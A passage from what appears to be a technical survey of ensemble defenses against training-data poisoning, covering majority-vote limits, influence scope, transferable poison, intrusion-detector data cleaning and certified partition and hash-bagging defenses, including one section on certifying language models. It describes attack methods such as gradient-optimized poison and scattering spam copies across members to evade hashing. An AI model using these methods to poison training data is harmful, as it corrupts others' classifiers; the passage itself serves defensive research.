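A vote can even be wrong more often than its average member. If exactly 11 of the 21 members are wrong on 57% of emails and none are wrong on the rest, the average member has an error rate of 30%, but the vote is wrong on 57% of emails. This pattern suits an attacker, who needs to mislead only 11 members to change the result.

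Independent errors stop helping once poisoned data makes each member wrong more often than right. If an attack raises each member's error rate on some kind of email from 30% to 70% and the errors stay independent, a majority vote of 21 members is wrong on 97.4% of those emails.

### The variance of a correlated average

Ensembles that average scores have a similar limit. Imagine collecting the training data many times and recording the score that each member gives to one particular email. If each member's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' scores have correlation $\rho$, the average of $M$ members has variance

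$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table gives the ensemble's variance as a fraction of a single member's. The last column shows how many independent members would reduce variance as much as 50 correlated ones do.

| Correlation | 5 members | 50 members | Unlimited members | Independent members equivalent to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |
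| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.118 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.902 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proved an equivalent formula for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that usually combine bootstrap samples with random choices of features. The variance that remains with unlimited trees arises because trees reuse the same training examples and because they tend to find similar rules in different examples. These similar rules leave some correlation even between trees that share no training examples.

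The formula leaves out bias, and averaging does not reduce the bias that poison adds to every member's score. Suppose a filter blocks emails that score above 0.5, and poison raises the expected score of a legitimate email from 0.2 to 0.6. If the members' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single member lets the email through about 16% of the time. The average of 50 independent members has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the ensemble practically always blocks the email.

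### Influence scope

The influence scope of a training example is the set of members whose training data contain it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, used it to work out how much poison an ensemble could possibly be guaranteed to withstand. If $S_i$ is the influence scope of example $i$ and there are $M$ members, the limit is

$$\bar r=\min|\Pi|\quad\text{such that}\quad\Big|\bigcup_{i\in\Pi}S_i\Big|>\frac{M}{2},$$

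where $\Pi$ is a set of training examples. In words, $\bar r$ is the smallest number of examples that together reach more than half of the members. An attacker who can alter that many examples could, in the worst case, change every prediction.

In a small case, five members each train on two of six examples.

| Training example | Members that train on it |
|---|---|
| a | 1 and 2 |
| b | 1 and 3 |
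| c | 2 and 3 |
| d | 4 and 5 |
| e | 4 |
| f | 5 |

No single example reaches three members, but a and b together reach members 1, 2 and 3, so $\bar r=2$. If each example went to only one member, the attacker would need three examples. With ordinary bagging on a large training set, each example is in about 63.2% of the samples, so a given example has about a 74% chance of reaching at least three of the five members, and one example is usually enough.

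Many predictions can change before the attacker reaches this limit. If the members vote four to one, with members 1 and 2 in the majority, altering example a can flip both their votes and change the result to two to three. If the vote were unanimous, the same change would still leave a three-to-two majority for the original prediction.

Finding $\bar r$ exactly is computationally hard for large ensembles, but there is a simple lower bound. If no example reaches more than $\Gamma$ members, the attacker needs more than $M/(2\Gamma)$ examples. Chen and colleagues use the number of training examples in place of $M$, but their argument gives the number of members. In the small case, the bound is $5/(2\times 2)=1.25$, so the attacker needs at least two examples.

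Chen and colleagues calculated guarantees for bagging on the Bank and Electricity data sets, using 20 members each trained on a random 5% of the examples. With a poison budget of one, they could guarantee that 4,449 of 10,000 test predictions would stay the same on Bank, and 9,348 on Electricity. With a budget of two, they could guarantee none on either data set.

Chance overlaps in training data can explain such a sudden collapse. On average, each example is used to train one of the 20 members. But Bank has 35,211 training examples, and by chance about ten of them would be used to train six or more members. Two well-chosen examples from this group can influence more than half of the ensemble. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed hash bagging, which limits how many members each example can influence.

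All these guarantees assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of every member that trains on it. This can be nearly true for a nearest-neighbor classifier and a particular target email, but is far from true for a word-count filter. In the 2011 experiments by Biggio and colleagues, practically every member trained on many poisoned examples, and the ensembles still did better than single classifiers. Exceeding $\bar r$ therefore doesn't guarantee failure, but ruling failure out then requires considering how the learning algorithm responds to poison, as well as the samples and votes.

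### Other things the members share

Two full-size bootstrap samples share about 40% of the training set, which is about 63% of the distinct examples in either sample. If each member instead trains on a random 2% of the examples, any two members share only about 2% of their examples.

Reducing the overlap doesn't help much if the poison is spread throughout the training set. Suppose an operator adds the 101 attack messages from the SpamBayes experiment to 10,000 ordinary ones and divides them all at random among 50 members, with no overlap. Each member gets about 202 messages and has only a 13% chance of getting no attack messages. About 43 of the 50 members therefore train on copies of the same attack, and the average poisoned share is still 1%.

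Steps that the operator carries out once, before dividing the data, can also affect every member. The selection of 20,000 words in the 2011 spam experiment was one such step. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe a similar step for Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. From about a million yes-or-no features, they kept the 5,000 with the largest values of

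$$\big|p(x_k=1\mid\text{malicious})-p(x_k=1\mid\text{legitimate})\big|,$$

the difference between the shares of malicious and legitimate apps that have feature $k$.

An attacker could try to make this step discard a useful feature. If 100 of the 5,000 malicious apps have the feature and no legitimate ones do, the difference is 2%. Adding about 2,400 apps with the feature that are labeled legitimate would reduce the difference to almost zero. The feature would then disappear from the list, and no member could use it, however the operator divided the apps afterward. Selecting features separately for each member would remove this single point of failure, but would not help if the added apps reached most members.

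A shared source of labels creates a similar risk. Drebin labels an app malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flag it. If only four scanners flag a new malicious app, every member that trains on the app learns to classify it as legitimate. Demontis and colleagues used Drebin only for test-time attacks, so they did not measure how much damage an attacker could do through the feature selection or the labels.

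### Poison that works on several learning algorithms

An operator might use several learning algorithms to try to make the members fail differently. Whether this works depends on how well poison designed for one algorithm transfers to the others. Demontis and colleagues tested this transfer on images of handwritten digits 8 and 9, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones.

Their attacker trains a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, and designs the poison to harm it. For a poisoned image $x'$ with label $y$, the attacker solves

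$$\max_{x'}\;L\big(D_{\text{val}},w^{*}\big),\qquad w^{*}\in\arg\min_{w}\;L\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},w\big).$$

The first part changes the image to maximize the trained surrogate's errors on separate clean data, $D_{\text{val}}$. The second part trains the surrogate's weights $w$ on the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned image. The attacker changes the image in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction that increases the errors fastest.

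The table gives the error rates of six target classifiers when 20% of the training set was poisoned. Ridge is another linear method, while the curved SVM can separate the classes with a curved boundary. All the targets were the more flexible versions tested. The forest had no limit on tree depth, and the others had weak regularization, where strong regularization would have kept the models simpler.

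| Poison designed against | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Ridge | Curved SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Logistic regression, strongly regularized | 40% | 37% | 33% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularized | 29% | 19% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| Curved SVM, weakly regularized | 37% | 29% | 14% | 42% | 5% | 8% |

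An ensemble of the three linear methods would combine three different algorithms but could still fail as a group. The random forest was unaffected, and the neural network was affected much less than the linear methods. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and neural networks are flexible enough to fit unusual poisoned images without changing how they classify the others. However, the researchers designed none of the poison against forests or neural networks, because they had no suitable methods for doing so.

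The contrast was weaker when the task was to recognize one person in photographs of faces, with only 300 clean training images. Poison designed against the strongly regularized logistic regression raised the linear SVM's error rate from 14% to 46%, but it also raised the neural network's from 16% to 33% and the random forest's from 21% to 30%. With so little training data, the poison harmed every member even though they used different algorithms.

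Keeping the algorithm secret gave little protection. On the digits, the linear SVM had an error rate of 34% when the attacker designed the poison with full knowledge of it, and 41% when the attacker used a strongly regularized ridge classifier as a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues explain that a simpler surrogate's errors can change more smoothly as the attacker alters an image, which makes harmful poison easier to find.

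They also looked for a way to predict transfer. If $\nabla\hat L$ is the gradient for the surrogate and $\nabla L$ the gradient for the target, their alignment is

$$R=\frac{\nabla\hat L\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla\hat L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}.$$

Alignment equals 1 if the same change to the poison is best against both the surrogate and the target classifier, and 0 if the best changes are unrelated. In the poisoning experiments, alignment was usually highest when the surrogate and the target had similar levels of regularization. But alignment was only weakly correlated (0.31) with the harm done relative to an attack with full knowledge. Members of a bagged ensemble normally use the same algorithm, the same regularization and similar data, so an attacker can expect good alignment among them.

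Neural networks can also share weaknesses. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) presents an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image, even if the attacker doesn't know the network's design. The attacker creates poisoned images that surround the chosen image in the network's internal representation of the data. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned. Using networks of different designs therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

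### Intrusion detectors trained on slices of time

Dividing training data by time can limit the effect of an attack that lasts only a few hours. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) used this idea in *Casting out demons* to clean the training data of intrusion detectors. Like HMM-Web, these detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and can learn attacks as normal.

They recorded 500 hours of traffic on each of three servers and processed it in four steps.

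1. Divide the first 300 hours into 100 slices of three hours and train one small model on each slice.
2. Let every model label each packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal.
3. Remove the packets that too many models call abnormal.
4. Train a single detector on the remaining packets and test it on the last 100 hours.

The vote decides which data to train on, while the final detector works alone. A packet's score is the share of models that call it abnormal, and the operator keeps the packet if the score is no higher than a threshold $V$. In some tests, models trained on more packets got more weight. If a share $N_p$ of the models have learned an attack as normal and all the others recognize it, the vote removes the attack as long as

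$$N_p<1-V.$$

With $V=0.35$, the method should therefore withstand an attack present in up to about 65% of the slices. But a low threshold also removes a legitimate packet from the training data if just over 35% of the models flag it as unusual.

The tests used two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both analyze short byte sequences in packets. The table shows their performance with and without cleaning, at thresholds chosen for the best detection.

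| Detector and server | Attacks detected, no cleaning | Attacks detected, cleaned | False positives, no cleaning | False positives, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

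Anagram detected no attacks when its training data was not cleaned, because the recorded traffic already contained attacks like those in the test. Even a false-positive rate of 0.10% produces many false alarms. On the server www1, the last 100 hours contained about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attacks, so that rate means about 775 false alarms. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious packets to a separate, closely monitored copy of the server that could check them automatically.

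They then put one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used to train the final detector. With $V=0.35$, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists, while its false-positive rate barely changed. The attacker needed only about 100 packets to reach all 100 models, out of about 2.3 million in the first 300 hours if traffic on www1 was steady. They tested only this extreme case, not whether the defense holds until an attack is in 65% of the slices.

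Cretu and colleagues found that poison in every slice did no harm when each copy was different. They used a program that disguises attack code by rewriting it each time. They put 20 versions into each of the 100 slices and another 100 versions into the traffic to be cleaned. Every model still flagged those last 100 versions as abnormal, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new to the models. The final detector performed as well as without the attack. The single repeated packet did far more damage because every model learned the same thing from it.

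Cretu and colleagues used information from other servers to repair detectors whose training data was poisoned in every slice. Each server built a second model from the packets it had removed as abnormal and shared that model with the others. In the tests, they poisoned one of the three servers at a time with each of four attacks, while the other two had caught the attack. Poisoning reduced the affected server's average detection rate to between 45% and 52%, and the shared models restored it to 100%.

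The quick version of the repair, which deletes the shared byte sequences from the poisoned model, took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false-positive rates. Rechecking the training packets and building a new model took 11 to 33 minutes and avoided the increase. Either version fails if the attacker can poison all the servers in the same way. A dishonest participant could also share a model of legitimate traffic to make the others discard it.

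### Testing an ensemble for joint failure

An operator can look for joint failure by simulating an attack on a copy of the training data. The simulation should cover the whole training process, including any feature selection, because testing the members alone would miss a weakness in an earlier step. After the usual sampling, the operator can count the poisoned examples in each member's data and calculate their share of it. An average across members can be misleading, because it is 1% both when every member's data is 1% poisoned and when a tenth of the members have 10% and the rest have none.

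The operator can also list the influence scope of each example and estimate $\bar r$. A simple method is to pick the example that reaches the most members, then the one that reaches the most of the remaining members, and so on until more than half are reached. The resulting estimate may be higher than the true minimum, but an attacker who could alter those examples would reach a majority.

The next measurement is how often the members make the same mistakes on clean test data, before and after the attack. If two members have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and are both wrong on a share $p_{12}$ of the items, the correlation between their errors is

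$$\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Suppose each of two members is wrong on 5% of legitimate emails before the attack, and both are wrong on 1%. Their correlation is about 0.16. After the attack, each is wrong on 30% and both are wrong on 24%, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The formula is necessary because joint errors rise with individual error rates even when the members are independent. Two independent members with error rates of 30% would both be wrong on 9% of emails. The correlation is best calculated separately for spam and legitimate mail, since an attack may affect only one of them.

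Correlations between pairs do not fully determine the result of a vote, so the operator should also record how many members are wrong on each email. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) studies ensembles that pick an odd number of members at random to vote on each item. Any number of voters can be the best, depending on how often different numbers of members are wrong at once. For example, if 10 of 50 members are wrong about an email, five random voters get it wrong about 5% of the time, and the full ensemble gets it right. If 30 of the 50 are wrong, five random voters get it wrong 69% of the time, and the full ensemble always gets it wrong.

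Bax found that estimating this distribution first and then calculating the error rate for each number of voters from it gives less variable estimates than measuring each error rate directly. An operator can use the same records to check whether adding members would help under attack or only make the mistakes more consistent.

The simulated attacker should design the poison against the whole ensemble. Poison designed against one member may depend on that member's particular sample and do less harm to the others, which would make the ensemble look stronger than it is. The attacker can train a substitute ensemble, choose the poison that most increases its combined error, and use that poison on the real ensemble. Drawing new random samples for the substitute simulates an attacker who knows the method but not the samples. Reusing the real ensemble's samples gives a harder test.

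The operator should also test the same number of poisoned examples concentrated in one period and then spread over the whole training set. In each case, the operator should try identical examples and then varied ones, because that difference determined whether Cretu and colleagues' method failed.

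## Limiting how many members one poisoned example can affect

Since 2020, researchers have designed ensembles that provably keep the same prediction despite a certain number of poisoned examples. Jia and colleagues call this number the certified poisoning size. It varies between test items because a lopsided vote is harder to overturn than a close one. The proofs for the three main designs make no assumptions about the learning algorithm. Like the influence-scope bound, they assume that one poisoned example can control every member that trains on it.

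### The proof for small random samples

Jia and colleagues start from an idealized ensemble that has one member for every possible sample of $k$ draws from $n$ training examples. If the attacker alters $r$ of the examples, a share $1-(1-r/n)^k$ of the members have at least one altered example in their samples. At worst, all of these members switch from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner then loses that share of the vote and the runner-up gains it, so the gap between them shrinks by twice as much. The prediction stays the same as long as twice the share is smaller than the original gap. Solving for the largest whole number $r$ gives the certified poisoning size for altered examples, leaving out some tiny rounding terms:

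$$r^{*}=\left\lceil n\left(1-\left(1-\frac{\text{gap}}{2}\right)^{1/k}\right)-1\right\rceil.$$

The paper derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on how well any test can tell two probability distributions apart. Here they are the distributions of samples drawn from the clean data and from the poisoned data.

For a training set of 60,000 examples and a vote of 95% to 5%, the gap is 0.9. With 100 draws per member, $0.55^{1/100}$ is about 0.99404, and multiplying the remaining 0.00596 by 60,000 gives about 357.6. Subtracting 1 and rounding up gives a certified poisoning size of 357. With 60,000 draws per member, the same steps give 0.598, then −0.402, which rounds up to 0. Even a unanimous vote gives only 0.693 before the subtraction, so the certified size is still 0, because a single altered example appears in most full-size samples.

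| Draws per member | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.9 | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 572 | 1,183 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 172 | 357 | 414 |
| 500 | 34 | 71 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 35 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues also give formulas for attackers who can only add or only delete examples. With 100 draws and a gap of 0.9, the prediction is safe against up to 386 added examples or 1,365 deleted ones. Deletion does the least harm because it only shrinks the clean training set.

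Nobody can train a member on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues train a limited number, usually 1,000, and estimate the vote shares from them. The estimates are cautious enough that the chance of any wrong guarantee among 10,000 test items is at most 0.1%. By their formulas, a unanimous vote of 1,000 members on a ten-class problem supports a gap of about 0.96, which lowers the certified poisoning size at 100 draws from 414 to 393. A unanimous vote of 50 members supports a gap of only 0.38 and a size of 127. With 20 members, the method must abstain however they vote.

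### What the tightness result means

Jia and colleagues proved that their certified poisoning size is tight. For any larger number of poisoned examples, there is a learning algorithm that produces the same vote shares on clean data but lets the attacker change the prediction or force a tie. Proving a better guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of the learning algorithm beyond the vote shares.

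Adding one example to an attack of 357 would not necessarily make it succeed, because the proof uses an artificial learning algorithm that switches to the runner-up whenever its sample contains poison. A real classifier trained on 99 genuine digits and one altered digit will often give the same answer as before. Bagging with full-size samples can therefore have a certified size of 0 and still provide the protection measured in 2011.

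### Results with small random samples

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test items that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least a given number. On the MNIST digits, an ensemble of 1,000 members, each trained on 100 draws, had a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. On the easier task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, certified accuracy was 96.95% at 50 poisoned examples. Three earlier methods with provable guarantees, which add randomness to the training process or the data, had a certified accuracy of zero in that same test.

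The color photographs of CIFAR-10 are harder to learn from small samples. Jia and colleagues used 500 draws per member and plotted the results. Larger samples made the ensemble more accurate without poison, but certified accuracy fell faster as the amount of poison grew. Chen and colleagues later applied the same proof to a smaller ensemble of 100 members, also with 500 draws each. Its accuracy on clean data was about 63%, compared with around 90% for a good single network trained on all 50,000 images. Its certified accuracy was 14% at five poisoned examples and 6% at 20. More members would have improved those guarantees by allowing less conservative estimates of the vote shares.

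Members can learn more from a small sample if they start with a network that already recognizes useful features. When Jia and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to extract features for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose significantly even though each member trained on only 100 draws. The guarantee then holds only if nobody has poisoned the ImageNet network, because every member depends on it.

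### Partitioned ensembles

When each member trains on a random sample, the number of members trained on a given poisoned example varies by chance. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) fixes that number at one.

1. Calculate a hash value for each training example from its content alone. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash value by the number of members. The remainder determines which member gets the example.
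3. Sort each member's examples and train it with a fixed random seed, so that the same examples always produce the same classifier.
4. Take a plurality vote, and break ties by a fixed rule.

The hash has to depend only on the example. If an operator assigned emails to members in turn as they arrived, one extra email at the start would move every later email to a different member.

Adding or deleting one example changes one member's training data and therefore at most one vote. As in feature partition aggregation, the number of additions and deletions a prediction can withstand is half the vote margin, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the margin if a tie would go to the runner-up. With more than two classes, the operator has to check every rival class and use the smallest result. Suppose 51 members vote 38 to 13 that an email is spam. The margin is 25, so the prediction is safe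 against 12 added emails. Even if all 12 reach different members and flip their votes, the result is still 26 to 25. An altered example counts as two changes, because the new version may go to a different member than the original did, so the same vote is safe against only six altered emails.

The guarantee still applies if the training set already contains poison when the members vote, because it holds whether the starting point is the clean set or the poisoned one. If the attacker added no more than 12 emails, the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without them.

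Identical copies of a poisoned email have the same hash value, so they go to the same member. An attack like the one on SpamBayes would therefore reach only one member if it sent exactly the same message 101 times. But the attacker can scatter the copies across the ensemble by adding a different random word to each one.

An ensemble needs at least $2r$ members to withstand $r$ added examples, even if its members always agree. The smallest web attack in the 2011 study added 20 queries to 10,000, so withstanding it would take at least 40 members with about 250 queries each. Withstanding the 101 SpamBayes messages would take at least 202 members with about 50 emails each. The largest spam attack in the 2011 study added 2,500 emails, so withstanding it would take at least 5,000 members with two or three emails each, too few to learn anything.

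Levine and Feizi tested their design on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The fourth column gives the number of additions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Data set | Members | Examples per member | Changes withstood | Ensemble accuracy, no poison | Average member's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
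| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | – | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

With 3,000 members on MNIST, the average member is wrong about half the time, but the ensemble is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. On the harder tasks, adding members soon weakens the guarantee, because members trained on too few examples disagree so much that the margins shrink faster than the number of votes grows. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the predictions are correct even without poison.

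The guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every member learn image features from the whole training set without labels, and gave each member only the labels of its own share. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 members withstood 392 changed labels and was 89.0% accurate without poison. The guarantee does not cover a spammer who sends new emails, because those emails would also affect the features that all the members share.

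Shared data preparation, such as selecting features once for all members, can also invalidate the proof. Levine and Feizi noticed that the code they had reused for one of their networks adjusted the brightness and contrast of images using averages from the whole data set, even when training on only a small part of it. They changed the code to calculate the averages separately for each member.

### Hash bagging

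In a partitioned ensemble, the number of members determines the size of each training set. An operator with 10,000 emails who wants 1,000 in each training set can have only ten members. Chen and colleagues proposed hash bagging, which lets the operator choose the number of members and the training set size separately while still capping how many members each example can affect.

The operator uses one hash function to divide the emails into ten groups of about 1,000 and trains a member on each. A second hash function divides the same emails into ten different groups, which gives ten more members, and a third brings the total to 30. An added email affects exactly one member in each set of ten, or three in all. An altered email can affect up to six. With 30 random samples of 1,000 draws, an email would also affect about three members on average, but roughly three of the 10,000 emails would by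 chance affect ten or more.

Capping the influence scope helped a great deal on Bank and Electricity, the two data sets where plain bagging's guarantee collapsed at two poisoned examples. The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions Chen and colleagues could guarantee would stay the same, using 20 members that each trained on 5% of the examples.

| Poison budget | Bank, plain bagging | Bank, hash bagging | Electricity, plain bagging | Electricity, hash bagging |
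|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,449 | 9,718 | 9,348 | 9,915 |
| 2 | 0 | 9,209 | 0 | 9,821 |
| 5 | 0 | 4,930 | 0 | 9,402 |

Twenty groups of 5% use up the whole training set, so hash bagging with 20 members needs only one hash function and is the same as a partitioned ensemble. With 40 members, each example is used to train two of them. The guarantees were about as good as with 20, because one poisoned example could still affect 5% of the votes. On image data, using more than one hash function made the guarantees slightly worse. Being able to choose the number of members is therefore more a convenience than a source of extra protection.

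Chen and colleagues also found a better way to count safe predictions. Levine and Feizi check each test item separately, as if the attacker could prepare new poison for each one, although a real attacker poisons the training data only once. Suppose three members classify three emails, and a different member gets each email wrong. Every vote is two to one, so an attacker who controls one member can change any single result. But whichever member the attacker picks, the other two still agree on the right answer for one of the emails. Counting jointly therefore guarantees one of the three predictions, while counting separately guarantees none.

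Joint counting is computationally hard in general, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups and added up the results. For 100 members on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a budget of ten from 45.7% to 48.4%.

### Guarantees, training cost and clean accuracy compared

Chen and colleagues compared the designs on Fashion-MNIST, 60,000 small pictures of clothing, using 100 members with 600 examples each. The table gives certified accuracy. These ensembles again use one hash function, so the last column also describes a partitioned ensemble with joint counting.

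| Poison budget | Random samples, fixed in advance | Random samples, Jia and colleagues' proof | Hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.5% | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 66.6% | 84.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 40 | 0% | 37.9% | 64.0% |

The first two columns differ so much because they are based on different attackers. In the first, the attacker knows which examples are in which sample and chooses the ones that affect the most members. The proof by Jia and colleagues concerns the average over all possible samples, so the attacker cannot exploit examples that happen to land in many samples. An operator who relies on that proof should draw the samples after the training data has arrived and keep the draws unpredictable.

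The table somewhat understates how well random sampling compares. An altered example counts twice against the budget under hash bagging but only once in the proof by Jia and colleagues, which also works much better with 1,000 members than with 100. By the formulas, an ensemble of 1,000 members, each trained on 50 random draws from 60,000 examples, can withstand 783 altered examples if all its members agree. A partitioned ensemble with 50 examples per member can withstand at most 300. Random sampling wastes some of the poison because several poisoned examples often end up in the same sample, whereas an attacker may be able to send each one to a different part of a partition.

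Levine and Feizi nevertheless report larger median guarantees on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than Jia and colleagues. The two papers used different networks, sample sizes and ways of counting alterations, so these results do not show which design is better. A partitioned ensemble does have the advantage that its guarantee is certain, with no 0.1% chance of error, and holds for any number of members.

A partitioned ensemble also takes little compute to train, since it uses each example once. By comparison, a bagged ensemble of 1,000 members with 500 draws each from CIFAR-10 processes ten times as many examples as the original training set contains. Hash bagging takes as much compute as one partitioned ensemble for each hash function it uses. Starting each training run also takes time. Based on the times that Levine and Feizi report, 3,000 MNIST members would take about 13.5 hours to train on one graphics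 processor, compared with 6.6 hours for 1,200, even though the total number of images is the same.

Accuracy on clean data depends mostly on how many examples each member gets, whichever design is used. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drop in accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million reduced-size images in 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.5% of images correctly, compared with 35.9% for a partitioned ensemble of three members and 18.3% for one of 16. In return, the 16-member ensemble can guarantee a prediction against at most eight added images.

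Training the 16 members took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3 because Wang and Feizi used narrower networks to match the members' smaller training sets. Classifying the 50,000 test images took six to eight times as long as with the single network because every member has to process every image.

The ensembles were not much better than their members. With three partitions, voting raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest choosing the number of members by training single classifiers on smaller and smaller parts of the data until accuracy becomes unacceptable, then dividing the size of the whole training set by the size of the smallest acceptable part. If a spam filter needs 500 emails to work well, a training set of 10,000 allows about 20 members and a guarantee against at most ten added emails.

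*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least $m$ clean examples, no defense can withstand more than roughly $n/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$. If the conjecture is true, a partitioned ensemble that uses the most data-efficient learning algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Better guarantees would then have to come from learning algorithms that need fewer examples.

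### The best guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that partitioning is still the leading defense against attackers who can add, delete or alter examples freely. Several refinements have strengthened its guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several members, following a planned pattern, and other researchers added the run-off vote that Hammoudeh and Lowd also used.

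For attackers who can change only labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop the assumption that one poisoned example can control a member. They calculate how many labels the attacker would have to change to flip each member's vote, then find the fewest changes that would flip the ensemble. Suppose five members vote four to one, and flipping the four in the majority would take 3, 4, 6 and 9 changed labels. The attacker has to flip two of them, which takes at least seven changes, so the result is safe against six. The usual proof assumes that one change is enough to flip a member, so it guarantees the result against only one changed label.

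The improvement is largest for ensembles with few members, because each member trains on more examples and its prediction is harder to change. On CIFAR-10, ten members with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 members did. Operators may therefore not need to split their data into so many parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealization, and does not cover added emails or altered features.

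Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend the work on random samples by adding random noise to the features and labels of each sample and to the test item. If the attacker can alter each example only slightly, the noise hides part of the change, so the proof no longer has to count every member that trains on an altered example as corrupted. Without the noise, their framework gives the same guarantee as Jia and colleagues' does. The framework also covers triggers in the test item, but it does not cover added or deleted training examples, so it would not apply to a spammer who sends new mail.

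Partitioned ensembles can also protect language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) train several models on separate parts of the data and have them vote on each next token (a word or piece of a word). Changing one token can change everything after it, so it is hard to guarantee that poisoning will leave a long answer unchanged. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how much poisoned data it would take to produce one particular harmful answer.

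For example, suppose 100 models give 60 votes to "add", 30 to "mix" and 10 to "pour". An attacker can make "mix" win by moving 16 votes to it from "add", but has to move 26 to make "pour" win. The method could rule out harmful tool calls (instructions that a model sends to other software) when attackers had modified up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, it could guarantee that the first eight tokens would stay the same. Running all the models for every token is slow, a problem Ghitu and Wicker had not solved.

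Other researchers try to prove guarantees for a single classifier. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) analyzes the training process, and its guarantees could be combined with those of an ensemble. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) determines exactly whether any permitted attack on an ordinary training procedure can succeed. Such calculations are hard to scale. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that one earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, while a faster method that tracks the possible range of a network's parameters gave useless guarantees after a few training steps.

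The figures Levine and Feizi published in 2020 still indicate roughly how much unrestricted poisoning ensembles can provably withstand. The 509 changes on MNIST are about 0.85% of the training set, and the nine on CIFAR-10 are 0.018%. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks that added up to 2% poison to the web detector's training data and up to 20% to the spam filter's.

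## Attacks tried on random forests and partitioned ensembles

The proofs for partitioned ensembles describe the worst case, so an ensemble may withstand far more poisoned data than its guarantee covers. Several groups tested this between 2022 and 2026, mostly with simulated attackers who did not know about the ensemble.

### Random forests with flipped labels

A random forest combines bagged decision trees with random feature subsets. In the usual version, the learning algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features each time it adds a question to the tree, whereas Ho's method chose one subset for the whole tree.

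Neither bagging nor random feature subsets keep wrong labels out of a tree, because every large bootstrap sample contains about the same share of them as the whole training set.

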